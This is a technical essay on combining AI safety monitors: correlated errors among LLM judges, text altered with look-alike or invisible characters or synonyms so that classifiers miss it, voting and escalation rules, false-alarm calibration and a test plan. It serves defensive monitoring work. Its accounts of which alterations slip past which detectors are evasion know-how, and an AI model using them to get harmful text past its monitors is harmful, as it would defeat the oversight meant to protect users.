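The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but erred independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the real judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

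More sophisticated voting rules did little to improve accuracy. One method, which estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, lowered accuracy to 70.7%, while weighting the judges by their accuracy raised it to 72.2%. On two other datasets, the best judge was clearly more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% versus 77.7% and 91.2% versus 88.7%. But an operator needs correct answers to identify the best judge, and might pick the wrong one without them.

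Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Choosing judges from different model families did not prevent their errors from overlapping. The correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 effective votes. Seven judges with the full panel's mean correlation would have been worth 2.09, so the selected judges' errors overlapped more than those of the full panel. Large developers mostly build their own tokenizers, so the panel almost certainly used several, but its errors still overlapped.

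### More votes or better voters

Strong models tend to share their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more often on a wrong answer if they have the same developer or architecture, are similar in size, or are both accurate.

The main panel in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The judges chose the better of two answers. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, so the ten were worth about as much as 3.51 independent votes. The researchers then compared several panels on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgments, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

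| Panel | Judges | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.77 | 70.5% | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

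On RewardBench, the panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. Its three members were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the small models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the strong models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel came first. In each test, the gap between the top two panels was only about seven pairs. These results may mean that diversity helps when the candidate monitors are about equally accurate but can't make up for a large difference in accuracy.

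Weak members can also make a vote less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

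Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above their average, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. It fell short of the best model partly because it counted a model that was right 58% of the time equally with one that was right 90% of the time.

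In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) likewise found that among 24 monitors of computer code, skill mattered but model lineage brought no measurable gain.

### What an average correlation hides

A low average correlation can hide a group of monitors that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing which answer counted as correct on some pairs, choosing pairs where judges biased by answer position had strongly supported the originally correct answer. With 20% of the pairs reversed, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. An ensemble of text monitors could fail similarly if several members garble the same characters.

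Pairwise correlations also can't show how often every monitor in a group fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general, and a toy case with three monitors and four dangerous texts illustrates it.

| Text | Missed by, case 1 | Missed by, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B and C | nobody |
| Second | A | A and B |
| Third | B | A and C |
| Fourth | C | B and C |

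In both cases, each monitor misses two of the four texts, each pair misses one text together, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But if one alarm is enough to flag a text, the ensemble catches three texts in case 1 and all four in case 2. If a majority must raise an alarm, it catches three in case 1 and only one in case 2.

Chen's ceiling follows because a system that always adopts one of its members' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. All 67 models in a sample from 21 providers failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the result suggests that estimates based on pairs can understate how often all the models fail together.

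### Evidence from altered text

All these studies used ordinary text, so they mostly measured errors of judgment. They don't show how monitors' errors correlate when a text contains look-alike or invisible characters. Monitors with different tokenizers might fail on different altered texts even if they misjudge the same unaltered texts.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) offers weak evidence that errors caused by form overlap less between judges. It tested whether four safety judges changed their verdicts after rewording that should have made no difference. For any two judges, the cases in which both changed their verdicts were less than a fifth of the cases in which at least one did. However, rewording is different from altering characters, and an overlap just under a fifth could be well above chance if the judges rarely changed their verdicts.

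The closest test of the idea comes from spam filtering. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) combined classifiers with different architectures and tokenizers, including one trained on altered messages, and tested the ensemble on spam with visible and invisible changes. They chose this design because earlier work had found that whether a text altered to mislead one model also misleads another depends more on tokenization than on architecture, word vectors or model size.

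The ensemble held up considerably better than single classifiers, particularly when a minority of its members could flag a message. This rule also produced more false alarms, so Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for bank messages and passcodes than for traffic full of advertising.

The result supports mixed ensembles but doesn't show what the tokenizers contributed, because the members also differed in architecture and training on altered messages helped by itself. That training carried over well to similar alterations, but poorly to look-alike characters when the training set had none. Separating the causes would require testing ensembles that differ only in their members' tokenizers.

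In Shill and Nandi's comparison, how a detector judges text clearly matters. They replaced about a fifth of each document's words with synonyms, which leaves no unusual characters for a tokenizer to garble. The table gives the share of machine-written documents that four of their detectors each caught, at a 1% false alarm rate on unaltered text.

| Detector | Method | Unaltered | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
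| Binoculars | compares two Falcon models' probabilities | 74% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | token probabilities | 69% | 22% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 24% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | trained classifier | 23% | 17% |

The trained classifiers lost much less, so they have a different weakness. But Binoculars still caught more of the altered documents than either classifier, so a builder who chose the second monitor only for its steadiness would have added a weak detector. These totals can't show whether it catches any documents that Binoculars misses.

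### When only one member reads the text correctly

Suppose three monitors score an altered complaint, and only the third has a tokenizer that handles the alteration. Their scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.92, and each has a threshold of 0.5. A harmless review with an odd turn of phrase could get the same three scores if the third monitor scores it wrongly. A rule that uses only the scores must treat both texts the same way, so it will either miss the complaint or wrongly flag the review.

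| Rule | Result for scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.92 | Altered complaint | Harmless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | one flag is enough | caught | false alarm |
| Average | 0.39, below 0.5 | missed | passed |
| Majority | one vote of three | missed | passed |
| Escalation if scores differ by more than 0.4 | goes to a stronger reader | depends on the reader | depends on the reader |

Averaging and majority voting work well when monitors make small, unrelated mistakes, but badly when one monitor has information the others lack. Even a score of 1.00 from the third monitor would raise the average only to 0.42. An operator could lower the threshold for the average to 0.35, but the system would then flag every text that all three monitors score at 0.36.

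An any-alarm rule keeps the third monitor's contribution and adds up everyone's false alarms. If each of three monitors flags 1% of ordinary texts and their false alarms are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 2.97%.

If three monitors each flag 1% of ordinary texts and a flag from any one of them counts, the total is between 1%, when they always flag the same texts, and 3%, when they never flag the same one. To guarantee a total of 1%, the operator has to limit each monitor to about 0.333%. Assuming independent errors would raise that limit only to about 0.334%. With the original thresholds, a majority rule would flag about 0.03% of ordinary texts if the errors were independent, and never more than 1.5%.

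These limits hold only for the kind of text on which the operator set the thresholds. An any-alarm ensemble containing Shill and Nandi's log-likelihood detector would flag nearly every text with added invisible characters, regardless of the other members' results. Operators should therefore remove these characters before running the monitors.

The same trade-off appears outside security. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one multimodal model in three different setups to pick out members of the public among speakers at city council meetings. Counting anyone whom either of two setups picked out found the most members of the public, 85.4%. Requiring two setups to agree gave the most reliable identifications, 93.0% of them correct. A majority vote of all three was right 87.7% of the time overall, against 86.7% for the best single setup. The setups differed in the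 input the model received, so changing the input alone can produce somewhat different errors.

Escalation takes more resources per text but avoids much of the any-alarm rule's problem if the system escalates the right texts. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models vote on whether programs were correct. When the vote was 4 to 3, Shu added a different source of evidence by running some of the program's tests. If the test result contradicted the majority, it replaced one of the majority's votes. The tests were needed for 16.2% of the programs and raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%.

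Replacing a judge at random with the test result also improved accuracy, but it hardly changed the panel's effective number of votes. That number is an average over all cases, while replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the vote is close. A builder who judged the test by its effect on the effective number would have rejected a useful addition. Using the test result alone would have been even more accurate, at 87.60%, but the test had an advantage because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the complete set of the same tests.

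To catch reading errors, a system should escalate when one monitor gives a very high score and the others give low ones, as in the disagreement alarm. If only one of seven monitors reads an altered text correctly, the vote is 6 to 1, and a system that escalates only 4-to-3 votes will accept the majority's mistake. The stronger reader should receive the cleaned text as well as the original, or it may make the same mistake as the six.

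### Four candidates for the next member

Candidates differ in what they receive. The table shows this for the word "water" with a Cyrillic "а" and no cleaning.

| Candidate | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Another subword model | short tokens, such as w, а, ter |
| Byte-level model | 119, 208, 176, 116, 101, 114 |
| Model that reads an image of the text | a picture that looks like "water" |
| Character-rule checker | code points from two scripts in one word |

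Another subword model is the easiest to find, since nearly every available monitor is one. It may split the word differently, but most subword tokenizers will still produce fragments. Altıntaş and colleagues found little difference between ordinary BPE tokenizers, and a builder can add NFKC normalization to any monitor. After the text is cleaned, a second subword model mainly contributes different training and perhaps better judgment, which can be good reasons to add it but are unrelated to its tokenizer.

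For a byte-level model, the plain word is 119, 97, 116, 101, 114, and the swap only replaces 97 with 208, 176. The model still has to learn that 208, 176 can stand in for 97, because the byte values don't encode what letters look like. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes two related designs: CANINE, which reads code points directly, and Charformer, which learns how to group characters.

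Altıntaş and colleagues found that typos caused small losses for ByT5, which is evidence for this kind of member. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) provides more evidence. Its byte-level model with seven billion parameters solved fewer unaltered programming problems than a comparable model with a tokenizer but held up much better when the problems were altered. The difference was largest for changes to spaces and indentation.

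Byte sequences are long, so they take a lot of computation to process, though newer designs need less. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) cites the Byte Latent Transformer, which performed about as well as Llama 3 with half the computation per use. These results cover general language tasks and code, not how well a byte-level model would score danger. A builder would probably have to train such a monitor, since most ready-made ones use subwords.

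A model that reads an image of the text receives roughly what a person sees. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin one in most fonts, so swapping them hardly changes the input. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) applies this idea to finding typed phrases in speech recordings. It turns the phrase into an image so that look-alike letters keep similar representations, and tests this by replacing up to 67% of the phrase's characters while leaving the audio unchanged. These phrases are short, whereas a monitor may have to read many pages.

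Invisible characters don't appear in images, so an image-based monitor reads the visible words correctly but misses any message that the invisible characters carry. It therefore needs to be combined with a check of the code points. These studies didn't test image-based monitors for safety, but a builder could try one fairly easily by sending pictures of the text to a general-purpose model that accepts images.

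Of the candidate monitors, a character-rule checker needs the least compute and differs most from the others. It can detect mixed scripts or hundreds of invisible characters without any training, and there is no particular reason for its errors to coincide with a language model's. But it checks only the characters, so it will miss a dangerous message written in plain letters and flag a harmless recipe copied from a badly made PDF.

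Simple rules can compete with trained monitors in unfamiliar settings. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) used legal contracts to test eleven monitors that look for planted instructions, and none was consistently better than a short list of text patterns. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none. The monitor that ranked altered contracts best mainly detected that someone had edited the document, whether or not the edit was hostile. The pattern list matched words and phrases, so the result only indirectly supports rules about characters.

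The rules also need testing on real traffic. *NormDetect* (2026) warns that a look-alike table applied everywhere also rewrites characters in ordinary web addresses, code and names. Its own test on 7,521 human-written documents found seven false alarms both before and after cleaning. For most systems, it makes sense for such a checker to trigger cleaning or escalation and leave the monitors to judge danger.

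### Counting what a candidate adds

A builder can compare candidate monitors by counting how many more dangerous texts the group catches with each one added, at the same total false alarm rate. Suppose two monitors split a 1% false alarm limit, with 0.5% each, and together catch 160 of 200 dangerous test texts. Adding a third leaves about 0.33% for each, so the first two need higher thresholds and now catch only 152. The third monitor improves the group only if it catches more than eight of the texts that the other two now miss.

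| Candidate | Catches alone, of 200 | Catches of the 48 the others miss | Ensemble catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 160 |
| Skilled, with similar weaknesses | 170 | 18 | 170 |
| Less skilled, with different weaknesses | 140 | 28 | 180 |
| Less skilled, with similar weaknesses | 120 | 5 | 157 |

In this example, the less skilled monitor with different weaknesses is the best choice, and the last candidate makes the ensemble worse. If the builder can't measure the overlap, the skilled monitor is the safer choice, because an ensemble that raises an alarm whenever any member does will always catch at least what its best member catches. Running the same count separately on plain and altered texts, after cleaning both, would show whether a candidate's extra catches come from better reading or better judgment.

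## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the assembled monitors

To compare candidates at the same total false alarm rate, the builder has to choose that rate. The right rate depends mostly on how rare manipulated text is.

Consider again a service that receives a million messages a day, 100 of them manipulated. Its alarm has a false alarm rate of 1% and detects 75% of manipulated messages, about the rate that Leong measured with Llama Guard 3 as the second monitor. The alarm goes off for 75 manipulated messages and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only 0.74% of its 10,074 alerts are correct. A team that spent one minute on each alert would need about 168 hours of work a day to find the 75 messages.

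The same result follows from a short formula:

odds that an alert is right = odds before the alert × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

The odds before the alert are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The alert multiplies them by 0.75 / 0.01 = 75, which gives 75 to 9,999. For half of the alerts to be right, the multiplier would have to be 9,999. At 75% detection, that requires a false alarm rate of 0.0075%.

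Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) complains that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be.

### Moving the threshold or adding a check

The operator can move the threshold, or send every alert to a second check and keep only those it confirms. The table shows invented but plausible rates for the same million messages.

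| Setting | Detection | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.74% |
| Lower threshold | 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Second check, independent errors | 67.5% | 0.01% | 68 | 100 | 40% |
| Second check, overlapping errors | 67.5% | 0.3% | 68 | 3,000 | 2.2% |

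Lowering the threshold catches 15 more manipulated messages but adds about 40,000 false alerts. The second check in the table confirms 90% of the true alerts. It confirms only 1% of the false alerts if errors are independent, but 30% if they overlap.

*Agentic Security* (2026) points out that the error rates of two checks multiply only if the checks err independently, and that the gain from combining them disappears as their errors coincide. Asking the same model twice with different prompts mostly adds delay. An unusual but harmless text, such as a recipe full of stray characters from a PDF, could easily set off two monitors that have the same weakness.

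A good second check can work on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for attempts to get dangerous weapons information from a chatbot. A probe reads the chatbot's activations and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of those flags may be correct, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

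Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers correlated with each other. The probe and the classifiers were all trained on the same kind of data, so reading activations instead of text was apparently enough to make the probe's errors more independent.

Leong recommends alerting only on sustained disagreement between monitors, which is another form of second check. The benefit is limited because one person's messages tend to resemble each other. Someone who writes every message in a style that one monitor treats as unusual will set off the alarm repeatedly.

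### Choosing representative traffic

A threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only on text similar to the text used to set it. Leong tested this with a detector that compares a classifier's recent scores with a stored set of earlier ones. The detector raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much, which may mean that the incoming text has changed. A false alarm here is an alarm on a stream of only harmless prompts.

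The false alarm rate was 4.3% on the harmless prompts used for calibration, which all came from one dataset. It rose to 23.4% on a mix that also included chatbot conversations, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Creative writing caused most of the problems. The DeBERTa classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong removed all prompts it scored as unsafe before the test, but the remaining creative-writing prompts still caused problems for the detector. Recalibrating the detector doesn't fix the classifier, which would wrongly flag most requests to a fiction-writing service. The mix also contained only about 2% code instead of the planned 15%, so the 2.6% figure is weak evidence about a coding assistant.

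The experiment covered one classifier and 3,768 prompts. Another type of detector's false alarm rate on the mixed traffic reached 100% in one run and stayed near 6% in another. An operator should therefore repeat a calibration before relying on it.

Even a large public collection of conversations can differ from a service's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, which favored the operator, but a system calibrated this way could also refuse more traffic than intended.

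Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 is the usual method, but it can also be unstable. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and chose a threshold this way for each run. The thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although F1 on ordinary test data hardly changed between runs. Most scores were probably so close to 0 or 1 that nearly any threshold gave the same F1. The choice matters only for texts with scores in between, so it is safer to set the threshold from a false alarm limit and to set it again after every retraining.

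A high F1 didn't prevent false alarms either. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 but still flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security topics that they took from public collections. Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test texts they had written themselves, but many remained on texts from outside sources. Harmless test messages should therefore come from real users where possible.

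### How many ordinary messages a threshold needs

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a study of automated factory inspection, gives a formula that works equally well for text. To claim with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most α, the smallest usable number of ordinary cases is

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

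For a false-alarm limit of α = 1%, the operator scores m = 299 ordinary messages and sets the threshold just above the highest score. If more than 1% of all ordinary messages scored above that threshold, the chance of drawing 299 with none above it would be less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 messages, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956.

These sample sizes are minimums. One strange message can determine the threshold, and a larger sample makes that less likely to matter. The messages also have to be independent, so 299 messages from three users are not enough.

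The same caution applies to a measured rate. In Leong's test, GPT-4o mini raised seven false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, a rate of 0.7%, but the 95% confidence interval extends up to 1.44%. A million harmless messages would produce 7,000 false alarms at the measured rate and 14,400 at the upper limit.

### Checking each language and script

A monitor can have a low overall false alarm rate and still raise many false alarms in one language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of small monitors for user prompts in 46 languages. An early version classified the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data, so the model had learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harmful content.

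Adding harmless translations helped only partly. The table gives the error rates of the smallest released model and of a later model from *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) that screens chatbot answers instead of prompts.

| Language group | False alarms, prompts | Missed, prompts | False alarms, answers | Missed, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Other European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
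| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 22.2% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The prompt model flags about two thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The answer model raises far fewer false alarms there, but misses 22.2% of harmful answers in the Indic group. The two tasks and test sets differ, so the columns don't show how much the later model improved. The second test also covers only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai.

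A separate threshold for each language can even out the false alarms. For the prompt model, a higher threshold in Hindi would spare many harmless users but miss more harmful prompts, so the operator has to measure both effects. *HaloGuard 2.0* likewise advises setting each model's threshold from that model's pattern of errors.

An operator can check a service's own monitors by sampling at least 299 ordinary messages for each language and script and reporting the false alarms for each group. Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters need separate groups, because the tokens and possibly the training data differ. Messages that mix languages also need separate groups. Translated English prompts are a poor substitute for real messages because they lack the same spelling habits, joiners and stray characters.

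### Monitors that return no score

All these calculations assume that every message gets a score. A reasoning model can use up its output limit before it answers. With Leong's limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all 100 attempts. With a limit of 500, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

In a first screening, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every input as dangerous, largely because the program recorded empty answers as 1.0. The empty answers came with no error message, and Leong at first suspected the models' safety training. A program with the opposite default would have recorded every harmful request as safe.

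The limit a model needs depends on the text. For o3, the share of valid scores at a limit of T tokens follows the curve

valid share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀))),

where T₅₀ is the limit at which half the answers are valid and k is the steepness. On simple harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 and k was 0.173. On harmful requests with added text, T₅₀ was 117 and k was 0.047. With a limit of 60 tokens, the formula gives valid scores for 92% of the harmless prompts and 6% of the harmful ones. An operator who tried out the monitor on everyday questions would conclude that it worked. The harmful requests were also longer and contained gibberish, so the test doesn't show which of these differences made o3 write more.

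To give valid answers 90% of the time, o3 needed 59 tokens on the harmless prompts and 164 on the harmful ones. A generous token limit doesn't solve the problem for every model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten altered harmful requests, even with at least 200 tokens.

A default score also makes a disagreement alarm unreliable. If the second monitor's empty answers count as 1.0, the alarm goes off for nearly every message the first monitor passes. If they count as 0, the second monitor seems to agree whenever the first has been misled into passing a message. The program should instead retry with a higher limit and, if that fails, send the message to another monitor or a person.

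Scores outside the permitted range need the same treatment. Leong's program read two answers about harmless prompts as 5.0 and 1945.0 and reduced both to 1.0, causing two false alarms. Other gaps are part of a monitor's design. The multilingual model in *HaloGuard 2.0* needs at least three tokens to flag an answer, so whether it can flag a very short one depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

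### A test plan

Once the thresholds are set and every message has a result, the builder can test the whole system:

1. Group the test texts into families, each consisting of an original and all its altered and translated versions.
2. Assign each family entirely to tuning or entirely to testing.
3. Apply every alteration to harmless and dangerous texts alike, and keep some kinds of characters out of tuning.
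4. Fix the cleaning program, the thresholds and the rule for combining scores before the test, and save a hash of every file.
5. Record the results for each monitor, for the disagreement alarm and for the whole system.
6. Repeat the test whenever a model, tokenizer, cleaning program or text library changes.

Shire and Kim keep all versions of an example in the same data split, as does *HaloGuard 1.0*. If one version of a restaurant complaint is in the tuning set and another is in the test set, a monitor can succeed by recognizing the complaint.

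Altering the harmless texts as well follows Shill and Nandi's two-sided test. Even careful tests omit this step. All the altered texts in *PIDS-Bench* are attacks, so they can't be used to measure how often a detector flags harmless messages that contain look-alike or invisible characters.

Keeping some characters out of tuning shows how the system handles alterations that the builder didn't expect. For example, the builder could tune on Cyrillic look-alikes and full-width letters, then add Greek look-alikes and circled letters for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how much higher a classifier can score on familiar data. Its classifiers used a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100) than testing on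 a dataset left out of training.

Thresholds also need to be tested on new kinds of data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that fixes one threshold at a low false alarm rate and checks whether that threshold still holds on datasets left out of training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses harmless prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only harmless prompts about coding in the test set.

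The next table uses invented numbers to show what a result might look like. The system flags a text if monitor A flags it or if the disagreement alarm goes off.

| Test texts | Monitor A | Monitor B | Disagreement alarm | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous, plain | 170 | 160 | 15 | 180 |
| The same 200, altered | 90 | 150 | 70 | 155 |
| 1,000 harmless, plain | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| The same 1,000, altered | 6 | 240 | 210 | 214 |

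The alarm raises the number of altered dangerous texts detected from 90 to 155, and the system flags only 0.9% of plain harmless texts. But it also flags 21.4% of altered harmless texts, and the individual monitors' results suggest that B is the source. The builder could clean B's input and run the test again. Breaking down the results by language, alteration and text length, and counting missing scores, would help locate such problems.

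Since both runs use the same texts, the builder only has to look at the texts whose result changed. Suppose the new version catches 12 dangerous texts that the old one missed, and misses 3 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each of the 15 changes would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement. A split of 9 to 6 would be almost no evidence.

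Even small software changes are reason enough to rerun the tests. Leong found that loading DeBERTa's tokenizer from the files saved with the fine-tuned classifier, instead of the original model's files, changed 8 of 2,520 scores by up to 0.20, although the classifier was the same. A quick first check is to compare the saved token numbers of the test texts with the new ones. If they differ, the scores need checking too. If another company hosts the model, the operator should regularly rescore a fixed set of texts, because the provider may update the model.

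### An experiment that isolates the tokenizer

This plan shows whether a set of monitors works, but not whether the tokenizers are the reason. To find out, a researcher would have to train monitors that differ in only one respect at a time.

The simplest design varies the tokenizer and the training data, which gives four kinds of monitor pairs. Everything else stays the same, including the architecture, the size and the method of turning the model into a monitor. The outcome is the rescue rate, the share of altered dangerous texts missed by one monitor that the other catches. Both monitors' thresholds are set to the same false alarm rate on altered and plain harmless texts. The table shows five possible results.

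| Same tokenizer, same data | Different tokenizers, same data | Same tokenizer, different data | Both different | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | the tokenizer supplies the useful diversity |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | the training data supplies it |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | each helps, and the gains add up |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | a new tokenizer helps only along with new data |
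| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | neither helps, so try another architecture or scoring method |

If R is the rescue rate, the average effect of the tokenizer is

½ × [ (R(different tokenizers, same data) − R(same, same)) + (R(both different) − R(same tokenizer, different data)) ].

In the third row this is ½ × [(20 − 10) + (30 − 20)] = 10 percentage points.

The two monitors in each pair need different random starting values. Without them, the monitors in the first-column pairs would be identical, so neither could catch anything the other missed. Altıntaş and colleagues gave their fourteen models shared starting values, which suits a comparison of single models, but here it would make monitors with different tokenizers artificially similar.

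The researcher should also train the monitors on the same amount of text rather than the same number of tokens, since some tokenizers fit far more text into each token. If the monitors are trained on different data, the two datasets should be equal in size and similar in quality. Otherwise one monitor may catch what the other misses just because it is better, so the researcher should also report each monitor's own detection rate.

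The experiment requires 24 models, with three training runs for each combination of four tokenizers and two collections. These models form 276 pairs, but the pairs share members and so aren't independent. The uncertainty therefore depends on the 24 training runs. Small models may be enough, since unusual text reduced accuracy by the same average amount at 300 million parameters as at one billion in Altıntaş and colleagues' tests.

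Repeating the test on cleaned text would show whether a second tokenizer is worth having. If its advantage disappears, the tokenizers differed mainly in how they handled characters that a cleaning program can repair, and the builder can get the same benefit by cleaning the text instead of adding a second monitor. If the advantage remains, it comes from how the tokenizers split ordinary characters. To measure the effect of normalization directly, two of the four tokenizers could be identical except that one applies NFKC first.

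Plain dangerous texts are another control. If pairs with different tokenizers also rescue more of these, the tokenizer has changed what the monitors learned, and the benefit isn't limited to unusual characters. Researchers could also use the same models to test Leong's suggestion that different tokenizers make it harder to mislead two monitors at once. They would need texts altered to mislead both monitors, because a tokenizer that helps with accidental damage may not help against someone who knows which tokenizers the system uses.
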